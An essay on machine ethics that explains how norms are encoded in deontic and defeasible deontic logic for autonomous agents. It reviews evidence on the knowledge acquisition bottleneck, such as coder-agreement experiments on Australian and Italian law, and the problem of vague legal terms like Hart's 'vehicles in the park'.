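# The knowledge acquisition bottleneck in deontic systems for autonomous agents, and ways to derive norms from concrete decisions

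## Agents that reason from encoded norms

An autonomous agent is a robot or program that acts without a person approving each step. When such agents work in hospitals, on roads or in people's homes, their designers need a way to keep them within the law and ordinary decency. Machine ethics is the field that studies how to do this. One of its older methods is to write the relevant standards as logical formulas, from which the agent infers, before acting, what it must, may and must not do. This method needs many correct formulas, and the difficulty of supplying them is the knowledge acquisition bottleneck.

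### Norms and deontic logic

A norm is a standard that makes an action obligatory, permitted or prohibited in given circumstances. In *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts*, Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2024) represent a norm with four items: the agent who holds it, a behaviour, a context, and a status (obligatory, optional or impermissible). For example, a duty to wear a helmet applies in the context of riding a bicycle.

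Deontic logic formalizes these statuses by adding an operator O to ordinary logic, where O p means "it is obligatory that p". The same operator expresses prohibition, since p is prohibited when its negation is obligatory (O ¬p). On the traditional definition, p is permitted when its negation is not obligatory (¬O ¬p). In standard deontic logic, the textbook system, O p holds if p is true in every world that counts as ideal from the standpoint of this one. One of its axioms, O p → ¬O ¬p, implies that the same action cannot be both obligatory and prohibited.

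Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2012) point out in *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* that the traditional definition of permission covers only weak permission, the absence of a prohibition. A sign at a building site that bars everyone except authorised personnel gives those personnel a strong permission, an explicit norm that makes an exception to a general ban. Strong permissions are common in law, so a notation for legal norms has to handle exceptions.

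### Why plain conditionals fail, and what replaces them

Suppose a designer encodes a ban on vehicles in a park as the conditional Vehicle → O ¬Enter, and the duty of an ambulance crew as Emergency → O Enter. When an ambulance arrives at the gate in an emergency, both conclusions follow. Together they contradict the axiom just mentioned, and in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction. The emergency can't cancel the ban because classical inference is monotonic, which means a new fact can add conclusions but never withdraw one.

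Writing the exception into the ban, as Vehicle ∧ ¬Emergency → O ¬Enter, works well enough for one exception. But somebody has to lengthen the rule for every further exception, and the agent has to establish that none of the listed exceptions holds before it can conclude anything from it. *Normative Reasoning for AI*, a report by Ciabattoni, Horty and colleagues on a 2023 seminar, records a widely held view that norms are defeasible, meaning that they hold in general but yield to exceptions and to higher-priority norms.

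Defeasible deontic logic builds this idea into the rules themselves. A rule has the form

    r: a1, ..., an ⇒[O] c

and reads: if a1 to an all hold, then c is obligatory, unless something defeats the rule. An arrow marked [P] introduces a permission in the same way. A complete theory consists of a set of facts, a set of rules and a superiority relation, written >, which states for pairs of conflicting rules which one prevails.

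Governatori and colleagues define when such a theory proves an obligation. If the facts do not already settle whether q is obligatory, the reasoner must find an applicable rule (one whose conditions all hold) that concludes O q. Every rule for the opposite of q must then either have a condition that does not hold or be defeated by a stronger applicable rule for q. The stronger rule need not be the one that first concluded O q, so several rules can jointly defend a conclusion.

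The park makes a convenient worked example, which Governatori and colleagues encode as follows:

    r1: Park, Vehicle ⇒[O] ¬Enter
    r2: Park, Emergency ⇒[O] Enter

With the facts Park, Vehicle and Emergency and no ranking between the rules, both rules apply and neither beats the other, so the reasoner derives neither a duty to enter nor a duty to stay out. Entering and not entering are then both weakly permitted, which gives an ambulance driver little guidance. If the ranking r2 > r1 is added, the reasoner can prove O Enter from r2, because r2 outranks r1, the only counter-rule. It cannot prove O ¬Enter from r1, because r2 opposes r1 and no rule for O ¬Enter outranks r2. For a family car, the fact Emergency is missing, so r2 does not apply and the ban stands without any proof that there is no emergency.

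In this encoding the ambulance has a duty to enter. If a lawmaker only wants to allow something, the exception should be a permissive rule. Australia's National Consumer Credit Protection Act bans credit activities in general and lifts the ban for licence holders. Governatori and colleagues encode the exception as CreditLicence ⇒[P] CreditActivity, ranked above the ban, so a licensee may lend but need not. They also use an operator, ⊗, for duties that arise when someone breaches an earlier duty. The rule Invoice ⇒[O] PayBy7days ⊗ Pay5%Interest ⊗ Pay10%Interest obliges the customer to pay within seven days. The customer must pay 5% interest only if they miss that deadline, and 10% only if they also fail to pay the 5%.

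The logic takes the ranking of rules as an input rather than deriving it. Governatori and colleagues require only that the ranking contain no cycles if the theory is to stay consistent. Olson and colleagues list three heuristics that designers of multi-agent systems commonly use to supply it: prefer the more specific norm, the more recent one, or the one from the higher authority. These heuristics can give different rankings, as when a new general statute conflicts with an old specific one, and then a person has to choose. Some apparent conflicts need no ranking. Olson and colleagues give the example of your sister saying that you must cook on Monday and that helping to cook in the morning is optional. They show that the two statements are compatible, since other cooking would satisfy the first.

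Governatori and colleagues prove that the time needed to compute a theory's conclusions in this logic grows only linearly with the size of the theory. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (Horner, Mateis, Governatori and colleagues, 2025) uses the logic to formalize an Australian telecommunications code, and *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (2026) uses it to encode a set of robot laws for an agent that plans its own actions.

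### A care robot and a pair of curtains

*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2024) follows one norm from a formula to the movement of a robot's arm. The robot works in a nursing home under a rule that Townsend and colleagues developed in 2022. In their method, lawyers, ethicists and domain experts draft a rule, look for conflicts and revise it. The robot should open the curtains when the user asks, unless the user is undressed, in which case it should leave them closed and explain why. If the undressed user is highly distressed, it should open them after all.

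Before encoding a rule in logic, an engineer has to decide what its words mean. "Tells" occurs twice in the original wording, once where the user asks for something and once where the robot makes a statement, and the two uses need different symbols. Troquard and colleagues argue that the "unless" in "the robot opens the curtains unless the user is undressed" specifies only what happens when the user is dressed. Listeners tend to assume that the robot does not open the curtains when the user is undressed, but the sentence does not strictly imply this, so the rest of the rule has to cover that case.

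The engineer then assigns letters to what the robot can sense (a: the user asks; d: the user is dressed; h: the user is highly distressed) and to the duties that may result (o: open; n: do not open; s: say why not). The rule becomes three conditionals:

    a ∧ d → o
    a ∧ ¬d ∧ ¬h → n ∧ s
    a ∧ ¬d ∧ h → o

The robot hears the request, which makes a true, and its sensors report that the user is dressed, which makes d true. A theorem prover finds that the rule, together with a and d, entails o, so the robot has an obligation to open the curtains. It passes this obligation to its planner, which works out the sequence of movements. If the user is undressed and calm, the prover derives n and s, and the robot explains itself instead of opening the curtains.

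These are formulas of classical logic, the kind that failed in the park example. They work here because the experts had already listed and ordered the exceptions, so each conditional can state in full when it applies. However, the compiled formula can grow with the square of the original rule's size. Deciding whether a set of such rules entails a given duty is also coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in the worst case. A classical prover treats o and n as unrelated letters, so an engineer who wants it to detect a clash between them must add a formula that excludes having both. In defeasible deontic logic, the two duties would conflict without an added formula, and a further exception would take one new rule and one new ranking, leaving the old rules unchanged.

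The choice of software affects the robot's behavior too. Troquard and colleagues also run the rule in Prolog and in answer set programming, two languages in which a program treats a statement as false if it cannot derive it. If the robot's camera returns no reading for d, the robot will therefore act as if the user were undressed. This default is probably safer with curtains, but someone should choose it deliberately.

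### Top-down, bottom-up and hybrid designs

People wrote the whole curtain rule before the robot met a patient. In a top-down system like this one, designers write the norms before the system acts. A bottom-up system acquires its norms from examples, conduct or feedback, and a hybrid system does some of each. The division comes from Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen's book *Moral Machines*, according to the website AIhub. The borders between the categories are not sharp. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* classifies casuistry, the practice of reasoning from particular cases, as a bottom-up approach. But at the 2023 seminar, Ilaria Canavotto presented a method she works on with John Horty and Eric Pacuit as a hybrid. They model it on common-law precedent, and one possible application is a robot childminder.

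Vishwanath and Slavkovik note a visible increase in machine-learning work in the field since about 2020. The case for hand-written axioms depends on what a designer can know about the agent before and after it acts.

### What explicit axioms are meant to buy

In *Toward Ethical Robots via Mechanized Deontic Logic*, presented at a symposium on machine ethics (AAAI, 2005), Arkoudas, Bringsjord and Bello suggested that machine-checked proofs could establish that a robot's action is permissible and, once translated into English, explain why. In *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006) went further, requiring that robots perform only actions that can be proved permissible in a deontic logic chosen by humans.

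Their example is an intensive care unit with two robots. The first looks after a patient on life support and could end life support to free organs for five other people. The second looks after a patient in severe pain and could delay an expensive drug to save the hospital money. The overseers have four candidate ethical codes. A harsh utilitarian code obliges the first robot to end life support, and an extended version also obliges the second to delay the drug. A humane code forbids the delay, and its extended version also forbids ending life support. For each code, the reasoner searches for a proof that the best outcome follows, in which both patients receive proper care. It finds one only for the extended humane code, so the overseers know to install that one. If the reasoner fails to reach a verdict, the robot suspends its action and people decide.

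Bringsjord and colleagues argue that proof is better than the more familiar practice of testing. A robot that passes every trial may still misbehave later, whereas a proof covers every situation that satisfies its premises. They acknowledge that standard deontic logic breaks down when people neglect their duties, as Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963. In their version of his puzzle, Jones ought to perform an operation but does not. It ought to be that if he performs it, he tells the patient so. If he does not perform it, he ought not to tell the patient so. These statements are coherent, yet in standard deontic logic they imply both that Jones ought to tell the patient and that he ought not to. A hospital robot will work with people who neglect their duties, so it needs a stronger logic.

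The choice of that logic is still an open question, so LogiKEy, the framework that Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre (2019) present in *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning*, lets the designer choose a deontic logic and change it easily. The framework has three layers, which are a logic or combination of logics, a legal or ethical theory written in that logic, and the concrete application. If an example in the application layer produces an absurd verdict, the designer can revise the theory or replace the logic. All three layers are encoded in higher-order logic, a very expressive language for which good theorem provers already exist. Higher-order logic is undecidable, so no prover can settle every question in it, but Benzmüller and colleagues report that this was often not a problem in their case studies, one of which was on European data protection law.

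In the care robot, the reasoner derived a duty and the planner carried it out. LogiKEy instead assumes that the planner proposes an action and a separate ethical reasoner checks it against the encoded theory before the agent executes it. The planner may be a neural network whose workings nobody can follow, because only its proposal has to pass the check, which also produces an explanation.

*A qualified defense of top-down approaches in machine ethics* emphasises two benefits, predictable behaviour and decisions that people can scrutinise. The curtain rule offers both. Anyone who reads its three conditionals can say in advance what the robot ought to do for any combination of a, d and h, and can afterwards point to the line that produced the decision. The proofs that Bringsjord and colleagues want would also guarantee that the robot complies.

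The guarantee depends on the premises being correct and complete. A valid proof that the curtains should open is of little use if the camera has mistaken a nightgown for a dress, or if the experts forgot a case. The hospital proof succeeds because the extended humane code almost states the outcome it is supposed to secure. Bringsjord and colleagues acknowledge that a real code would have to classify every basic action available to the robots as permissible, obligatory or forbidden, but they wrote out only two for their example.

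## What the knowledge acquisition bottleneck is and how it has been measured

The difficulty of writing out enough rules is older than machine ethics. Builders of expert systems, programs that reason from if-then rules collected from human specialists, ran into it in the 1970s. They could reuse the inference software, but for each new subject they had to collect new rules from specialists, who often could not explain how they reached their judgements. Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford University, called this step the bottleneck of the field.

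Law seemed to offer a way around the bottleneck, because legislators have already written the rules down. In 1986 Marek Sergot, Robert Kowalski and four colleagues published *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, which turned a statute on who counts as a British citizen into rules that a computer could execute. *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs* (Horner, Mateis and colleagues, 2025) calls that paper seminal, but still names a "knowledge representation bottleneck" as the major obstacle to automated legal reasoning. Machine ethics faces the same problem. The Viennese research fund WWTF's description of *Acquiring and explaining norms for AI systems*, a project led by Ciabattoni, Horty and Mateis, lists the acquisition of norms as a central challenge of the field and calls manual encoding impractical.

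The knowledge acquisition bottleneck is the difficulty of getting enough correct knowledge into a system in a form it can reason with. Encoding norms requires a vocabulary and, for each rule, its conditions, its exceptions, its rank against competing rules, and whether it is an obligation, permission or prohibition. A mistake in any of these can change what the agent concludes it must do.

### Other ways for a deontic system to fail

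Sileno (2024), in *Code-Driven Law NO, Normware SI!*, asks of any law turned into code whether it takes in all the relevant facts and rules, whether the formalization is correct, and whether the reasoning tool is robust. The bottleneck concerns missing rules and incorrect formalizations, not missing facts about the case at hand or a slow or faulty reasoning tool.

Slow inference is a separate problem, but the one most easily confused with the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. Steen (2025), in *A Reduction of Input/Output Logics to SAT*, works with a family of deontic logics that store each norm as a pair: a condition and what ought to be the case if it holds. Deciding whether an obligation follows from such pairs is coNP-complete in the basic versions, and harder still in the versions that can handle conflicting norms. Steen's program hands this work to fast solvers for propositional logic,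 but it takes the norms as given, so it can't help if they are wrong. Conversely, the DAPRECO knowledge base already encodes the EU's General Data Protection Regulation at length, but Steen finds few automated reasoners for the kind of logic it uses.

The bottleneck does not include deontic paradoxes such as Chisholm's, which are a problem of the logic itself, since anyone can write down their norms correctly. Steen shows that a logic gives the sensible answer if it drops the violated norm before drawing conclusions. The bottleneck also excludes faulty perception and cases where a robot derives the right duty but fails to carry it out, because the encoded norms may be perfect in both.

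### The hours that encoding takes

Horner and colleagues report that an experienced coder manages four to five pages of legal text a day, with a serious risk of burnout. They call this figure anecdotal but say an experiment confirms it. Cristani, Governatori and colleagues (2025) describe that experiment in *Explainability by design*. They recruited thirty people, most of them jurists, and taught them the basics of defeasible deontic logic. The fourteen who did well in a trial then each encoded the same seven extracts from Italian law. They needed four seconds per character on average, or about two hours for a page of 1,800 characters. At the slowest rate, each character took about three times as long as at the fastest.

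Two hours a page comes to four pages in a working day, which matches the anecdote. But the seven extracts fill less than six pages, or about twelve hours' work for each person. The experiment therefore can't show whether anyone keeps up this pace for months, and it did not measure burnout. The two papers are also not fully independent, since Guido Governatori is an author of both.

Cristani and colleagues had expected that the encoding of test cases would take hardly any time. It took as long per character as the encoding of the law itself. They estimate what this would mean for the Italian Criminal Code, which has 832 articles and about 436,000 characters:

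| Task | Hours |
|---|---|
| Encoding the articles | 485 |
| Finding test cases | 485 |
| Encoding the test cases | 1,455 |
| Running the tests and correcting errors | 388 |
| Total | 2,813 |

The articles account for only about a sixth of the total, so a rate in pages per day understates the work considerably. The total is about 23 months of one person's time, which a justice ministry could easily afford, but labour is not the whole problem. Cristani and colleagues reject splitting the code among 26 people, which would nominally cut the work to about a month, partly because the team would need time to resolve discrepancies between coders. They expect that time to be long and leave it out of their estimate.

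### Three coders and one Copyright Act

Coders build rules from atoms, basic formal statements such as complaint(X), which is true if X is a complaint. A reasoner treats atoms with different names as unrelated, even when a human reader can see that they mean the same thing. If one coder writes resolvable15Days(X) and another writes resolveIn15Days(X) for the same condition, a rule that concludes one will never trigger a rule that depends on the other. A team therefore needs a shared vocabulary as well as sensible individual rules.

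Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2023), in *Encoding legislation*, measured how much coders differ when they separately encode the same legislation. Over two weeks in late 2020, three legally trained research assistants, who had already worked together on a larger encoding project, encoded sections of the Australian Copyright Act 1968. In the first week they separately encoded four sections that allow fair dealing with a work for research or study, criticism or review, parody or satire, and reporting the news. At the start of the second week they met for two hours and agreed on a list of atoms, then separately encoded three other sections, on what copyright in an original work consists of, which works have it, and what infringes it. They had up to seven and a half hours for each set.

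A program then compared the coders in pairs. It divided the number of atoms two coders shared by the average number the two had written, and did the same for rules. If two coders had written fifty atoms each and had five in common, their similarity would be 10%. Witt and colleagues then edited the files by hand to make capitals and verb tenses consistent, remove words such as "the", and repair rules that would not run. After these edits, they repeated the comparison.

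| Range across pairs (mean) | Working alone | With agreed atoms |
|---|---|---|
| Atoms, as written | 0–12% (4%) | 52–63% (58%) |
| Atoms, after tidying | 30–56% (40%) | 81–88% (85%) |
| Rules, as written | 0% (0%) | 0–3% (1%) |
| Rules, after tidying | 11–29% (17%) | 27–53% (39%) |

Horner and colleagues also cite these results but swap two sets of figures. They give the second week's results before tidying as the first week's results by meaning, and the first week's tidied results as the second week's exact matches. "By meaning" also overstates what was compared, because the tidying mostly concerned syntax, so two rules with the same effect but a different structure could still count as different.

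It is not surprising that no rules matched in the first week, because a rule can match only if all its atoms match, and hardly any atoms did. In the second week, 58% of atoms matched, but only 1% of rules did. If atoms matched independently of one another, a rule with four atoms would match about 11% of the time. This rough calculation suggests that the coders also built their rules differently, which a common word list cannot prevent.

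Some of these differences are harmless. "If A or B, then C" can be written as one rule or two. One section of the Act gives the owner of copyright in a literary work the exclusive right to rent it out in a sound recording, unless the work is a computer program. One participant wrote this as a single rule with "not a computer program" among its conditions, while another wrote a general rule and a higher-ranked rule for computer programs. Witt and colleagues accept both versions as technically sound.

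Other differences could change a legal outcome. One participant used a single atom for "research or study", while another split the phrase into eight. An Australian court has considered research and study separately, so the single atom may omit a distinction that the law makes. Another provision lists matters to which "regard shall be had" in deciding whether a dealing is fair. Two participants encoded these as obligations. The third encoded them as plain consequences, so the program infers that anyone deciding the question is considering the listed matters. In that version, a decision-maker who ignored them would breach no obligation.

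The experiment had only three coders, too few to estimate how often such differences occur in general. The sections of the Act they coded also differed between the two weeks, so the agreed vocabulary may not explain all of the improvement.

### Training coders to agree

*An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology* (2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, describes an attempt to do better on the same Act. Its method gives coders five grammatical patterns for turning sentences into atoms. For example, "copyright subsists in the work" has a subject, a predicate and an object, and becomes Copyright_Subsist_Work. Eight students in Dhaka learned the method and worked in two groups of four.

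While the researchers monitored them, the two groups produced 87% identical rules, or 97% counting rules with the same meaning. When the groups encoded other sections without monitoring, the figures fell to 18% and 37.5%. The students had received the same training for both tasks, so the monitoring may explain much of the difference. If so, the high figures show that coders agree when somebody steers them towards one reading. The monitored sections may also have been easier, because many of the preprint's illustrations of the method come from them. A comparison between groups also does not capture any disagreement that the four members of a group settled among themselves.

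Still, 18% is much better than the zero that Witt and colleagues found for coders working alone, although those coders were more experienced. A strict naming method probably does help, but well over half of the rules still differ in meaning once supervision ends.

### One expert encoding, two counts

Researchers usually score an automatic translator by comparing its output with an encoding by human experts, called a gold standard. Horner and colleagues used one for three clauses on complaint handling in the Australian telecommunications code. An earlier team reported 65 terms and 36 rules in this encoding, but Horner and colleagues counted 69 terms and 52 rules and do not explain the difference.

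This disagreement is about how to count the rules in a finished encoding, so it is weaker evidence than the copyright experiment. It still affects measurement, because a translator that reproduced 33 of the expert rules would score 92% on one count and 63% on the other.

The expert encoding is also incomplete. One clause requires a supplier to explain its internal prioritisation and escalation processes if a consumer is dissatisfied with how long a complaint will take or asks for it to be treated as urgent. The experts encoded the duty for dissatisfied consumers but left out those who ask for urgent treatment. A customer-service agent that relied on this encoding would lack the rule requiring it to give them this explanation. Some of the language models that Horner and colleagues tested included the missing case, but the scoring method counted it against them.

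### Interpretation, links and upkeep

*From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches* (Burdon, Huggins and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers now treat encoding law as interpretation and question the earlier view, held by many coders, that it is literal translation from one language into another. If so, better training would not remove the disagreement between coders, because they may be choosing between readings that the text leaves open.

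In one of Cristani and colleagues' test cases, a man poisons his brother with arsenic after years of abuse. Italian law raises the penalty for homicide to life imprisonment if the killer used poison or acted with premeditation. The participants reached contradictory conclusions. One argued that the abuse amounted to provocation, a mitigating circumstance that could offset the use of poison but probably not the premeditation. Two lawyers who had never heard of deontic logic could have the same disagreement, because it has nothing to do with logical notation.

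A coder usually can't ask a court whether an encoding is correct. Witt and colleagues explain that Australian courts decide only actual disputes about rights and duties, so they don't give advance rulings. Horner and colleagues conclude that a true gold standard would exist only for provisions that courts have already interpreted in litigation. A coder can ask a legal expert instead, but Bartolini, Lenzini and Santos, who worked on the EU's data protection law, point out that the experts who should validate the formulas are unlikely to know the formalism.

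Witt and colleagues cite the Australian government's "robodebt" system as an example of the harm an unnoticed legal error can do. The system matched data automatically to find people who had supposedly been overpaid welfare. Because of legal errors in its code, it raised hundreds of thousands of wrongful debts, and the resulting class action ended in a settlement worth more than 1.8 billion Australian dollars.

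Even a correct reading of one provision may be useless without the provisions it refers to. The telecommunications code forbids a supplier to close a complaint unless the consumer consents or the supplier has complied with certain other clauses. A coder can write an atom for "has complied with clause (c)", but that exception can never apply unless the rules for clause (c) produce exactly the same atom. The copyright coders faced a similar task with the Act's definitions section, which affects nearly every other section. Witt and colleagues recommend mapping such links before encoding begins.

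Cristani and colleagues graded their extracts by how far they depend on other layers of law, and found a weak negative correlation (−0.29) between this grade and the time coders took per character. Coders were thus slightly faster on the more dependent texts. Cristani and colleagues attribute the correlation to the greater difficulty of those texts, but greater difficulty should make coding slower. With only seven short extracts, the correlation may well be due to chance.

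Keeping encodings up to date is the part of the bottleneck with the least evidence. A legislature can amend an Act, and a court can change what a phrase means without changing the text. Somebody then has to find every rule that depends on the change and test the encoding again. Witt and colleagues had their coders put an asterisk in the description of any atom that needs human interpretation, so a later maintainer can at least see where to look. However, neither they nor Cristani and colleagues measured the hours needed to keep an encoding current.

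### What disagreement adds to slowness

Money or faster tools can fix slow encoding, but they are less effective against disagreement about what a text means. A second coder may interpret the text differently, and a program that encodes a thousand pages overnight still has to use some interpretation of each. Two competent teams could therefore start from the same statute and build robots that act differently, each with a valid proof that it is doing its duty.

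The experiments do not show how often this would happen. Witt and colleagues mainly compared the text of the encodings and ran only preliminary tests on decided cases. Cristani and colleagues tested encodings on six scenarios, found errors in about 6% of cases on average, and concluded that legal coding is reliable. But their participants had first exchanged and corrected their encodings, and people from the same group then encoded the scenarios with the encoded law in front of them. Cristani and colleagues concede that the error rate would rise if different people encoded the scenarios. Encodings that look very different may still agree on most ordinary cases. A better experiment would have independent teams encode the same law and test all the encodings on the same large set of cases, including awkward ones.

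Defenders of hand-written axioms can reply, with some justification, that these difficulties arise in sprawling subjects like copyright and not in narrow, stable domains. All the participants in the Italian experiment agreed that a woman who orders a set of knives by telephone, after testing them, has made a contract of sale. Witt and colleagues mention that one section of the Copyright Act, which only defines which legislatures the word "Parliament" covers, needs very little interpretation. Researchers have also used defeasible deontic logic to encode traffic rules and a building code.

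A speed limit should be easy to automate, since applying it means comparing one number with another. Speeding is also a strict liability offence, according to Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability*, so the program doesn't need to establish why the driver was going too fast. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Greg Conti tested this in *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* by asking 52 programmers to automate the enforcement of speed limits, using speeds that a sensor had recorded in a car during a commute of about an hour. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) lists the paper among those at a robotics and law conference at Stanford.

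*Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) describes how the programmers had to decide whether each reading above the speed limit was a separate offence or an unbroken run of them counted as one. The limit itself does not settle this. A police officer with a speed gun takes a few readings, but the sensor produced a continuous stream. If a sensor takes a reading every second, a driver who speeds for five minutes has committed 300 offences under the first interpretation and one under the second, even though both programs correctly compare the driver's speed with the limit.

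A road authority could settle this with one sentence that every programmer could then follow. Narrow domains therefore still require interpretation, but they leave fewer choices open, and often an authority can make those choices. The effort is also worthwhile if the same rule applies to millions of cars. The norms for a care robot in a private home are much harder to settle, because they come from law, professional practice and the habits of the household, and no single authority can say which reading of "highly distressed" is right.

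## Why vague terms and unforeseen exceptions resist encoding in advance

Critics of hand-written axioms argue that the axioms would be incomplete even if a justice ministry hired enough coders to encode every statute and the coders never disagreed. Agents meet situations that no drafter foresaw, and the general terms in a norm do not settle all of them. Nobody can list every exception and every ranking between norms beforehand. The axioms will therefore give no answer, or a wrong one, in some cases that matter.

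If the critics are right, extra labour makes such cases rarer but never eliminates them. How rare they become depends on the norm and on where the agent works.

### Vehicles in the park

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the standard example in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart distinguished a core of settled cases from a "penumbra" of debatable ones, which the wording alone cannot decide. In *The Concept of Law* (1961) he called this feature of general terms "open texture", a phrase he took from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann. A term has open texture if its meaning does not settle whether it applies to unforeseen cases.

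The park ban encoded earlier includes the atom Vehicle as a condition. The logic can derive what follows if Vehicle is true, but not whether a delivery robot on six small wheels makes it true. An engineer has to decide that, and a better dictionary may not help. Hart thought that rule-makers cannot know every combination of facts the future will bring, and that their aims are unsettled until an unforeseen combination arises. A council that bans vehicles to keep its park peaceful has not yet decided how much peace it would give up to let children drive electric toy cars there.

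Lon Fuller, replying to Hart the same year, doubted that even a term's core meaning settles whether a rule applies. He imagined local patriots who want to mount a military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle by any ordinary definition, but it is far from obvious that the ban should exclude it from the park.

An engineer could avoid the uncertainty by defining a vehicle as any motorized object that weighs more than 25 kilograms. The program could then classify every object at the gate, but some of its decisions would be wrong. It would turn away a heavy electric wheelchair and admit a light electric scooter at full speed.

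A precise rule is sometimes better than a vague one, even if it fits some cases poorly. *When logic lays down the law* (2018) examines an EU regulation on the driving and rest periods of truck and bus drivers, which computers enforce using recordings from a device in the cab. The regulation is often unclear, so programmers decide what is lawful. The paper argues that legislators should draft such texts precisely enough to compute. A driver can plan around a fixed rest period even if it is slightly too long for some journeys.

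Making other norms precise would defeat their purpose. As Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) note in *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, drafters choose terms like "reasonable distance" and "due care" to keep the norm flexible across contexts. A fixed gap of 30 metres would be too short on an icy motorway and far too long in a traffic jam. Logicians can formalize some of the reasoning these terms involve. Pasetto (2022), in *A Computational Framework for Formalizing Rules and Managing Changes in Normative Systems*, develops a logic for gradable adjectives, which apply by degrees. But someone still has to decide how much distance is reasonable on a given road.

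Open texture still leaves clear cases. A park robot that stops family cars and lets pedestrians through will almost always be right. Hart's argument establishes that some cases will fall outside the core, but not how many.

### Twenty rules about one white line

A solid white line on a road looks much less vague than the word "vehicle". The basic written rules for this line, Sign 295 in German law, forbid vehicles to cross or straddle it and, where it separates oncoming traffic, require them to keep to the right of it. An engineer might encode this only as "do not cross".

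Zin and colleagues list twenty rules that come from German court decisions on the sign. About eight merely apply the ban to a particular manoeuvre, such as turning left into a driveway. Several others do not fit a plain "do not cross":

| Rule from the court decisions | Relation to "do not cross" |
|---|---|
| A driver may drive across a line that marks the edge of the carriageway. | Exception |
| A driver may not cross an edge line on the left-hand side to park on the verge behind it. | Exception to that exception |
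| A driver may cross the line in exceptional cases. | Exception with no list of cases |
| Properly stored cargo may project over the line if traffic on the right would otherwise be in danger and oncoming traffic would not. | Exception to a separate rule that no part of a vehicle or its cargo may project over a centre line |
| A driver must not even begin to overtake if the lane is too narrow to do so without crossing. | Duty that applies before the car reaches the line |
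| Crossing the line does not breach the general ban on overtaking. | Limit on which norm the driver has broken |
| A pedestrian who crosses the road may trust that no vehicle is coming from the left in the oncoming lane. | Entitlement for somebody who is not driving |

An encoding in defeasible deontic logic can handle the first three rows with a general ban and three further rules:

    w1: SolidLine ⇒[O] ¬Cross
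    w2: SolidLine, EdgeLine ⇒[P] Cross
    w3: SolidLine, EdgeLine, LeftSide, ParkOnVerge ⇒[O] ¬Cross
    w4: SolidLine, ExceptionalCase ⇒[P] Cross

The rankings are w2 > w1, w3 > w2 and w4 > w1. Under them, a car may cross an ordinary edge line to park on the verge, but not a left-hand one. However, w4 never applies, because no sensor detects that a case is exceptional and no other rule establishes it. A car that follows these rules will therefore wait behind a broken-down lorry until the lorry is towed away.

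Courts have filled in part of the missing definition. By 1960 they had allowed drivers to cross the line to get past a parked vehicle if this endangered nobody, though not if the obstruction would last only a moment. An engineer can turn that into a rule for ExceptionalCase, but will then need rules for danger and for how long a moment is. The courts also took a long time to work out what the sign implies. The solid line became a standard marking in Germany in the 1930s, and in 1987 the Federal Court of Justice was still considering whether a driver on a narrow road with such a line may rely on not being overtaken. (It held that she may.)

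One of the twenty rules concerns a driver who wants to cross the line to identify an offender, using a power that German criminal procedure gives private citizens. The rule forbids crossing if the offence had no harmful consequences. A plain "do not cross" happens to give the right answer here, but an engineer who had never thought about citizens' powers of arrest could not have known that. The rule also leaves open what the driver may do if the offender has just injured someone.

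Anyone can now encode the list, and an agent with all twenty rules would drive better than one with a plain ban. But the list reflects questions that had already come before a court. It also contains vague terms. For example, a driver who overtakes without touching the line must keep a "sufficient distance" from other road users.

### Foreseeing exceptions and rankings

Twenty rules form 190 pairs and two hundred form 19,900, but these counts alone do not show that ranking all norms in advance is impossible. Only rules with opposed conclusions need a ranking, and a general principle can rank many pairs at once. Pasetto describes the familiar principle that the higher authority prevails, under which treaties rank above constitutions, constitutions above legislation, and legislation above local regulations. He represents this hierarchy as a partial order, which may leave some pairs unranked.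 It does not rank two rules about the same road sign if both have the same authority.

The more serious difficulty is noticing that two rules can clash. In the white-line encoding, w3 forbids a driver to cross a left-hand edge line to park on the verge, while w4 permits crossing in exceptional cases. Suppose the engine catches fire and the left-hand verge is the only safe place to stop. Even if the engineer has classed fires as exceptional, w3 and w4 both apply and neither outranks the other, so the reasoner can prove neither the ban nor the explicit permission. Adding the priority w4 > w3 is easy, but someone must first think of such a case.

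How often an agent meets such surprises depends on where it works. A warehouse operator can keep out cyclists, children and burning cars, so the claim that agents meet unforeseen situations applies much less to a warehouse robot than to a car. Ciabattoni and colleagues report that a working group at the 2023 seminar saw confining machines to environments where they cannot violate norms as one way of regulating them. The group added that no one can entirely rule out unintended violations even then.

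Human drivers cope with incomplete rules partly because other people judge them afterwards. A driver who edges through a red light to let an ambulance pass can explain herself, and the police may excuse her without changing the rule. The designer of an autonomous car has to decide beforehand whether to encode a permission for such cases. That permission will apply in every car that runs the software, including in situations that only resemble the one the designer had in mind.

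### "Must", "should" and "be considerate"

Britain's road rules pose a further difficulty because they mix law with advice. In *The Highway Code*, "MUST" and "MUST NOT" mark legal requirements. A driver who breaks one commits an offence and can lose their licence or, in the most serious cases, go to prison. Many other rules use "should", and according to Cycling UK's *Changes to the Highway Code*, failing to follow these is not in itself against the law but may affect the outcome of a criminal or civil case.

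If O is the only operator for obligation, encoding "should" as O makes advice as strict as law, while leaving it out produces a car that ignores much of what British drivers expect of each other. A second operator for advice, ranked below the law, would be better, but it would not represent how much a court would hold a particular breach against the car's owner or manufacturer.

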